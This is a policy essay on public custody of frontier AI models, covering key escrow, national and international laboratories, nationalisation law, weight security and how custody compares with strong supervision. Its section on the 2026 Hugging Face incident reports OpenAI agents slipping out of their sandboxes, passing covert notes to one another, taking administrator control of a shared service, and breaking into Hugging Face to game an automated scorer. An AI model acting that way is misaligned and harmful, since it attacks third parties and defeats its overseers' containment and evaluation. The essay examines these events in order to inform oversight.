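A developer with permission to run a sealed model could also avoid escrow by distilling it, which means training a new model on its answers. The new model would have different weights and a different hash, so the key holders would have no control over it. Leading laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear others will distil them, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A custodian could require developers to deposit any distilled model, but it would first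 have to find out that the model existed. Even an ordinary update changes the hash, so developers would have to make a new deposit after each one.

Escrow also quickly loses its value as a means of control, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. If the key holders took six months to decide whether to unlock a model, anyone might be able to download a similar one by then.

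A retired model can stay sealed for years, but a popular one must be decrypted constantly, because every machine that runs it loads the weights each time it starts. Asad and Grunseid measured decryption at about 10 gigabytes a second for each chip, fast enough for 16 chips to load a two-terabyte model in about 13 seconds. Officials are much slower, and if a service ran on 2,000 groups of chips that each restarted once a week, the holders would receive about 12 requests an hour, day and night.

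The holders would have to let computers answer requests under a standing permission, renewed perhaps every day. A shorter permission would let the holders stop the model sooner by refusing renewal, but a fault in their own computers would also interrupt the service sooner. Splitting the key improves reliability. If three of five key servers were needed and each were down 1% of the time, independently, there would be too few working servers for about five minutes a year, whereas a single server would be down for more than three and a half days.

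### The escrow agent as a target

Governments have tried key escrow before, for private conversations. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so in principle one president could direct both.

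The chip also had a technical flaw. Each call included a block of data that the police needed to identify the chip and recover the key to the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace this block with a false one. The receiving chip checked the block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not decrypt it with the escrowed keys. Few people bought telephones with the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

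The argument returned when police and intelligence officials in the United States and Britain said that encrypted phones and messages were hiding evidence of serious crimes. Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that guaranteed government access would prevent engineers from deleting keys after use, which is one of the best ways to limit the damage from a theft. They added that it would make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. They also warned that whoever stored the keys would attract the most capable attackers, and cited the recent theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. In 2024, American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information that the police had requested under court orders.

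Some of these objections are weaker for AI models. A custodian would look after a few dozen models in perhaps a few hundred buildings, whereas message escrow would have to cover billions of devices. Message escrow also creates a way for someone other than the sender and receiver to read a message. Some of a developer's staff can already access its weights, so sealing them could reduce the number of people able to steal them. But a single model may be worth billions of dollars, and the key servers must stay connected to the outside world because the models are used daily.

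The holders would be a less attractive target if the key also required a share that only the developer had. A thief would then need the developer's share as well as three of the five public ones. If the developer's security also failed independently with probability 0.1, the risk of theft would fall from 0.86% to less than 0.09%. The public holders could still stop the model by refusing their shares, but they could not run it without the developer.

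## National and international laboratories

A public laboratory would be the fullest form of custody because it would train the model itself, leaving no private copy at the start. Escrow usually begins after training, which gives the developer a chance to keep a copy. The laboratory could also run or stop its model without a company's help, and a company could use the model only if the laboratory supplied it.

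The laboratory would control only its own models, however, so the more ambitious proposals would also ban frontier training elsewhere. This would create a single project, in which only one organisation in a country or alliance may pre-train frontier models. The proposals differ over who would train the model, hold its weights, decide on its release and be allowed to use it.

### Public models today

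Governments already train some models. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) lists Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI laboratories. The best-known model from these laboratories is probably Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb described earlier. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model released two and a half years earlier, and about an eightieth of its estimate for Grok 4.

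A public laboratory that trains a model does not necessarily keep custody of it. Apertus's developers published its weights so that others could inspect it and build on it, and nobody can now stop anyone from using it. Singapore's SEA-LION project made several of its models by adapting open-weight models from Google and Meta to Southeast Asian languages. Both approaches make sense for small countries that want models in their own languages, but no public laboratory is known to have trained a frontier model.

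### Turning failing companies into national laboratories

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail financially. They think the companies could well fail, because frontier models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, the leading models are much alike, and open-weight developers soon release similar ones for free.

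Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The researchers would work in national laboratories that Congress would oversee. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, under strict rules on prices. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and investors would get no generous payout. The laboratories would take no advertising money, and the government would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

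The plan would do less for safety than for public access. It would take effect only when a company ran out of money, so a dangerous but profitable developer would stay private. Google's laboratory could survive heavy losses on AI because the rest of the company makes so much money. Schneier and Sanders also want the models to be "open", and if that means publishing the weights, the government would give up custody of each model on the day it was released. If the weights stayed secret, every regional operator would need a copy, which would give thieves more places to attack unless the laboratory sealed the copies.

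There is also some tension in the argument, because if the leading models are nearly interchangeable and free ones soon catch up, a national laboratory would own little that people couldn't get elsewhere. This matters a lot if the laboratory is supposed to be a custodian, though it may not for a cheap public service.

### A single American project

Other proposals assume that the government would act because AI was becoming too powerful. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman had said AGI might be better as a government project, although he didn't think this was likely.

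Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer if the US government creates one, without arguing that it should. Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower by law to approve or forbid the training and internal use of large models. One example she gives for choosing its members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board would make binding decisions.

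The project would need the board's consent at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before pre-training starts;
2. after pre-training and before post-training;
3. before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up their research;
4. before the model gets access to more data, chips or other systems.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they show that a reactor design should suffer a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the fraction, but a two-thirds requirement on a five-member board would mean four yes votes. At least one would have to come from outside the largest party, whereas a simple majority of three could all come from it.

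Stopping a training run would be much easier than continuing one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt by calling a designated person in the project. A remote switch wouldn't be possible because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. The president couldn't approve a run that the board had rejected.

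This is a careful design, but it depends on safety cases that nobody yet knows how to make for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A board that held to the standard might therefore stop the project for years. If the president and Congress had created the project to beat China, they would press the board hard to accept a weaker case. The board would also judge only technical safety. Other officials would decide what to do with a finished model, and the design barely covers whether the public could ever use it.

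### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments have considered an international custodian for a dangerous technology before. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan for atomic energy. A board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written most of it, with much help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and itself run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could continue safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine.

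Lilienthal's group considered leaving the plants under national control and sending inspectors, but decided this wouldn't work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The group also thought that an authority doing its own research would attract better scientists than an inspectorate would, and that these scientists would know what to look for.

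Both arguments apply to AI. If only one laboratory may do frontier training, an inspector who finds a large undeclared run doesn't have to decide whether the model would be dangerous. The laboratory's researchers would also understand new training methods that a supervisor might miss.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further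 without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were not building bombs. The Soviets also expected the Americans and their friends to outvote them in the new authority. Stalin may have been determined to get the bomb on any terms, but the failure doesn't prove that a more generous offer would have failed too.

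An international AI laboratory would face the same difficulty over who gives up what first. It would also have to deal with the private companies that own frontier models, whereas no private company owned an atomic bomb in 1946. Compliance would be harder to verify than with uranium, which others can measure, because a country can't easily prove that it has kept no copy of a model's weights.

### A CERN for AI, and MAGIC

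One precedent is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who call for a "CERN for AI" can mean different things. Such a laboratory might offer computing time to any large AI project, work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study how to make AI safe. It could do all of this without controlling anyone else's models, so most versions would not amount to custody of frontier AI.

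Belfield thinks CERN is a poor comparison for frontier models. CERN's work has little military value, so rivals can share its results and scientists can make most of the decisions. A frontier model is worth stealing, and governments would want a say in its military uses. He considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed something much closer to the atomic plans. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to prevent training runs above a set size, and would later track chips and restrict their export to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

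The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4. The two Swiss universities used six times the limit to train Apertus. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit as algorithms improved, so MAGIC would have had to police universities and medium-sized companies almost from the start.

The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be scientific discoveries, which members could share at almost no cost. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would let new work go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial.

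Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a site cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, with prison for staff who leaked secrets. They cited the Manhattan Project, which employed some 130,000 people, as a large project that stayed secret, but spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Secrecy would be even harder in a laboratory that recruited from every member country. Hausenloy and colleagues recognised this conflict and suggested that many countries could join the ban while far fewer people worked on the most advanced models.

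The MAGIC proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. Its design depends on the ban, because without it MAGIC would be a slow and cautious laboratory among faster ones.

### Projects among allies

Belfield's alternative is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under an American-led programme. Allies including Britain, Canada and Norway joined in tiers, and those that paid more got more technology and earlier aircraft. He puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, roughly what he expects the data centres for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP to cost. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

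The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and absorb the remaining frontier projects later. Allies have bargaining power because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and they don't show whether the allied project is slightly or hopelessly less feasible than the others.

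Forethought has a more detailed plan for a coalition, which includes the split key described earlier and would be modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States most of the votes, and replaced those agreements with a permanent treaty in 1973. Forethought says this model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon or a science project.

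The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to train models with perhaps three to ten times as much compute as anyone would otherwise use. The coalition would own the models, and half its computing power would be in the United States. Votes would follow shares:

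| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and these include choosing the company, deploying a model, publishing its weights and limiting whom it may be loyal to. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough. If one founder with an average share of 1.9% refused, the others would need votes from non-founders.

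However, companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits that condition.

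Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

Member countries could allow other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the coalition's approval and with checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would restrict today's companies less. Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A time limit makes it easier for countries to join an untested institution, but by the deadline the coalition might be too powerful for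 anyone to make it renegotiate.

The motive for sharing control is a fear that the first project to build AGI could become a kind of world government, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explores. The coalition plan's author has since become less sure that it is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

### A public pre-trainer above competing firms

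All these projects would give one organisation both the best model and the right to decide how people use it. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, think that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good for this reason, though they are very unsure. They suggest limiting such a project to pre-training and safety testing. A comment in the discussion below their note develops this into a "Pre-Training Project", which would work as follows:

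1. Only the project may use more compute for pre-training than developers have used before.
2. It tests each model for catastrophic dangers, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. This requires some post-training, because a model fresh from pre-training mostly continues text, and testers might not see what it could do.
3. It supplies the model to more than five private companies.
4. The companies post-train the model for different purposes, build products, test them for those purposes and compete for customers.

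The project may also post-train models to help with its own research, but it may do nothing else. It can't sell to the public, charge monopoly prices or lobby politicians.

Of the laboratory designs, this one is closest to a central bank above competing banks. The Fed alone creates reserves, but it leaves banks to decide which households get mortgages. Similarly, the project alone would create the most capable base models, but companies would decide whether to use them to build a tutor or a tool for lawyers. Customers treated badly by one company could switch to another that used the same base model. The project wouldn't have to approve every product, but it would still have to decide when a new model was safe to supply, which is a much larger decision than setting an interest rate.

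Whether the project keeps custody depends on how the companies receive the model. If they get the weights, custody ends at delivery, although they would still need the project for its next model. If the weights stay on the project's machines and companies adapt them there, the project keeps custody, but it has to run a large cloud business and can see much of what its customers are doing. Sealed weights in the companies' own data centres would be a compromise, if the companies could not break the seals.

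The line between pre-training and post-training would also be hard to maintain, because reinforcement learning could make a base model far more capable after it had passed its safety tests. The law would therefore have to limit post-training too. If the project used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each company could use a tenth as much, each would still have 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. The project or a separate supervisor would need to test the strongest adapted models again.

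Keeping the project within its own limits would be harder. After a 100-day run on 145,000 chips, it would have a new model and many idle chips. Even if the chips worked only a tenth as efficiently as in training, they could run about 29,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at once, each producing 100 tokens a second. The project could use these copies for safety research, as intended, or to plan its next budget dispute with Congress.

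Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its limits, and note that limits set by policy are easier to reverse than competition. The commenter also accepts that nobody has shown the limits would hold. Several rules might help:

- The law could list what the project may do and forbid everything else.
- Every qualified company could get each model on the same day and at the same published price, so that the project couldn't reward its friends.
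- The project could send any surplus to the Treasury, as the Fed does, so that it couldn't build up money of its own.
- Outside auditors could keep a record of every large job on its chips, including its own research.
- The project could have to supply each model within a fixed time, unless it had published a safety reason for delay. Otherwise it could keep the best models for itself.

The Fed's history suggests that such limits work fairly well in normal times but loosen in a crisis. The Fed normally lends to banks and buys government-backed debt, but in 2008 it used emergency powers to rescue the insurer AIG, and in 2020 it bought corporate bonds. Both decisions had a basis in law, and many economists think they prevented something worse. But a model can do many more things than a loan, and a pre-trainer with a similar emergency clause could start operating its models in the outside world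 just when the public had the least time to object.

| Design | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Anyone who downloads them | The same institutions | Anyone |
| Schneier and Sanders | National laboratories | The laboratories and perhaps regional operators | Public managers, with oversight by Congress | The public |
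| Hastings-Woodhouse | One US government project | The project | Mostly unsettled; the board approves internal use | Project staff, for approved purposes |
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | The laboratory | World leaders and experts | Member countries, once the results are safe |
| Belfield | Companies and allied governments | The partnership | The partners jointly | Partners, on agreed terms |
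| Forethought | Companies under contract | Nine founders, each with part | Two-thirds of votes | Members and countries in good standing |
| Pre-Training Project | One restricted project | The project, and perhaps the companies | The project supplies companies, which release products | Companies and their customers |

### How private assets would pass to the state

A government could acquire an existing developer's models by buying the company. OpenAI alone would cost $850 billion at the valuation used earlier, about 170 times what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. Belfield expects nationalising the leading companies to cost trillions at market prices. The owners might also refuse to sell.

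The government could then try to take the company by law. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. Taking the company would override a refusal to sell, but the government wouldn't pay much less for it. Schneier and Sanders propose avoiding most of the cost by having the government wait for the company to fail. Even then, it might have to bid against Microsoft or Amazon for what was left.

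Taking only the weights could cost the government less. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so a company would probably have a claim to compensation. The amount would depend on what the company lost. If the government took a copy and left the original in use, the company might lose little. If the government took exclusive control, it would owe roughly the profits the model would have earned before rivals overtook it, and both sides would argue about that figure for years.

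A ban on private frontier training might require no compensation. Courts usually treat a rule that limits the use of property as regulation, and call it a taking only if it goes too far. Chips would keep most of their value under a ban, because their owners could still use them to serve customers. But a ban would give the public laboratory no models, staff or data centres, so it would have to build, buy or hire its own.

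The president probably couldn't do any of this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to do so. Congress had considered and rejected such seizures five years earlier. The Defense Production Act then allowed the president to requisition property, but Truman had not used its procedures. The act no longer includes that power, so a president who seized an AI company today would have a weaker statute to rely on unless Congress passed a new one.

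The steel companies got their mills back. An AI company that won a similar case would get its data centres back too, but nobody could be sure that the government had deleted every copy of the weights. To protect the company, a court would have to stop the seizure within hours.

Belfield and Forethought avoid these problems by paying companies to take part. This is cheaper and would probably meet less resistance in court. But the companies' engineers would then do the training, and the public project would have to make sure none of them kept a checkpoint.

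### Talent and speed

No government can seize researchers, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave rather than work for civil-service pay, which is capped at around $200,000 a year for most American officials. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A national laboratory could pay more than the civil service does, since private contractors employ the staff at nearly all the Department of Energy's laboratories, but it couldn't come close to the offers Altman described. If the law banned private frontier training, Meta would have less reason to make such offers.

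Security rules would drive away some researchers. Many of the best researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, who can't easily get clearance for secret work. MAGIC would also stop its scientists from joining similar projects after they left, which might protect secrets but would discourage applicants. But some researchers might prefer a public laboratory to a company, and Forethought hopes that an international project would attract people who would refuse to help one country dominate the rest.

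A single project could speed up or slow down AI development. Davidson and Hadshar point out that it could combine everyone's chips, but would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If three companies each had 145,000 chips, a merged project could finish a 100-day training run in about 33 days, but two or three months of extra approvals would cancel the time saved.

Commenters on the note disagreed about the historical evidence on centralising research. One argued that fusion research slowed drastically after governments concentrated their funding on one type of reactor, the tokamak, and neglected other designs. Another replied that better magnets and electronics had to come first, so fusion may have been centralised because it was hard. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it had almost no private competitors to replace, so it can't show what happens when a government merges several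 successful companies.

Another commenter thought that ordinary management would decide the matter. A laboratory's progress depends on thousands of small choices about hiring, data and faulty code, and the best of several competing companies will probably make these choices better than a single organisation with no rival. Some people would welcome a slower project because it would leave more time for safety research, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that bureaucracy is a good way to gain that time, since it would slow safety researchers too.

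## What custody would do for safety

Supporters of public custody claim that it would improve safety in four ways: the overseer could itself stop a training run or withdraw a model, companies would have less reason to rush, the weights would be harder to steal, and officials would see what developers were building. Even an ordinary regulator would do better on most of these than the voluntary arrangements the United States had in 2026. The useful comparison is therefore between a custodian and a strong supervisor with inspectors inside each company, live access to its records, and the legal power to order an immediate stop and forbid a restart.

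### Stopping a run or withdrawing a model

A company ordered to stop running a model can delay, argue or go to court while the model keeps running. A custodian could keep the model off during the dispute by cutting power to the chips or refusing to renew the key to the weights.

However, companies have so far stopped when officials wanted them to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They also sometimes slow down without being asked. In August, OpenAI told the administration it planned to delay Astra, its next flagship model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A strong supervisor could fine companies as well as rely on their goodwill, so it could expect at least as much cooperation.

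Custody would therefore matter mainly for the rare company that refuses or has lost control of its model.

Stopping a training run is fairly cheap, because it can resume from the last checkpoint. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 145,000 of them idle costs about $145,000 for half an hour and $7 million for a day. An overseer can therefore afford to stop a run before investigating. A supervisor could require a company to do this, but one losing $7 million a day would have a reason to interpret the rule narrowly. Withdrawing a released model is more expensive because it interrupts the work of everyone who uses it.

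### Racing between companies and with China

A developer that fears losing customers to a rival may cut its safety tests short. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's controls, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

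Holding one company's weights would do little about this rivalry. Ending it would require a single project, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams inside that project could still race each other. They also note that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. If every developer had to pass the same tests, none would gain by skipping them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government define in advance when AI that does AI research becomes too dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides.

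Competition can also reward safety. Companies look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers will notice if a model deletes their files, but they can't know how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tested.

OpenAI's pause is some evidence that competition does not always keep a company from pausing, since OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" while its main competitor carried on. But it paused only after its own agents had attacked another company.

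Another argument for having fewer projects holds even if none of them rushes. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building a model that escapes control with disastrous results. With three independent projects, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because the companies use similar methods, and a careful company might find a safety technique that the others could copy. Also, if there were only one project and its model escaped, nobody else in the West would have a comparable model to help contain it.

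The effect on China is harder to predict. If American developers are six months ahead and merging them adds three months, the United States could spend up to nine months on safety work without falling behind. But if China responds by merging its own developers and gains five months, the American lead shrinks to four. China might also try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the race with China would intensify. They add that it might be politically difficult to pause a project founded to beat China, even with a large lead.

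Regulators already face this pressure. On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models hours before the ceremony. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had told Trump the order's 90-day review would slow American companies against China. The order he signed in June provided for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. A custodian that wanted to hold back a model for a year would face the same argument.

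### Protecting the weights from thieves

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
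| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of work and help from government security agencies. In the meantime, they advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely watched systems and to give fewer people access to the weights.

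In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days, giving security staff a good chance of noticing. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a determined state.

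Attackers have improved too. RAND measured them partly by how many skilled people they could employ, and AI agents can now do some of that work. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. People who could previously manage only a level 3 attack may therefore become able to carry out a level 4 attack.

Custody could help by giving the weights the protection of a government's security agencies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for unreleased models. Both arguments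 support government help or compulsory standards at least as much as they support custody. The government could send experts, share intelligence about attackers and require level 4 security while the companies kept their weights.

Governments also lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Other attackers soon used one of them to disrupt computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

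A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try earlier and harder. If each of three companies had a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project would make a theft less likely as long as its own risk stayed below 49%, even if it attracted much heavier attacks. But a theft from it could expose the most advanced model in the West, whereas a theft from the least secure of three companies might yield a less capable one.

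Davidson and Hadshar add that a very large project could be harder to defend in some respects, because it would have more staff and buildings. They think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker attackers from stealing weights than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive. Stopping weaker attackers is a benefit if the main fear is that terrorists or criminals will get a dangerous model, though open-weight developers may release a similar one within months.

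### Seeing what developers are building

A custodian of compute would know about every large job on its chips, including a developer's internal research, and a custodian of weights would know whenever somebody loaded a model.

Inspectors could learn most of this without custody. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the United States does with large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons while they are being made.

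A company can choose what to show an inspector, or fail to record something important. A custodian that ran the machines could keep its own records, but a supervisor could also require companies to send copies of their logs to a separate system that they couldn't edit. Either way, someone would have to understand the logs, and staff who work with the model every day are better placed to do that than officials.

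### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The tests ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

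The sandboxes shared a service for installing software. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed around then, but the leaders who later dealt with security incidents did not understand how much the agents were communicating. If the law had required companies to report such events, a supervisor would have received a warning six weeks before the attack. A custodian would have needed the same report, because holding the weights or counting the chips would not have revealed the notes.

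On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A custodian could have stopped the test without asking anyone. An inspector could have ordered OpenAI to stop it, given the power to do so, and there is no sign that OpenAI would have resisted. But either would have had to see danger in activity that OpenAI's own staff had judged acceptable.

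The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Here too, a custodian or a supervisor could have insisted on an independent check before the restart. The check would have kept the agents off the internet only if it had found another flaw, because they got back on the next day by a different route.

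Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get credit for tasks they had not solved. OpenAI had not installed the check they were trying to defeat.

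A custodian that renewed a key every day would probably have renewed it throughout the attack, because nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in until 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier without knowing who was responsible.

Custody would have made a clearer difference after that. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked up the weights. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. If every copy had needed an outside key to run, this checkpoint would have stopped at the next renewal. A key system run by OpenAI itself, which a supervisor could have required, would also have been enough in this case because the company wanted to shut the models down.

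The investigation also showed the value of a legal right to information. OpenAI chose which dates the three researchers could study, did not let them examine its own response and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, except where they said so, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, which would need deep access and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The law could give a supervisor that access. The supervisor would also need skilled staff, because the three researchers had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

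### The training pauses of 2026

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack itself and to early evidence that Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human help. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

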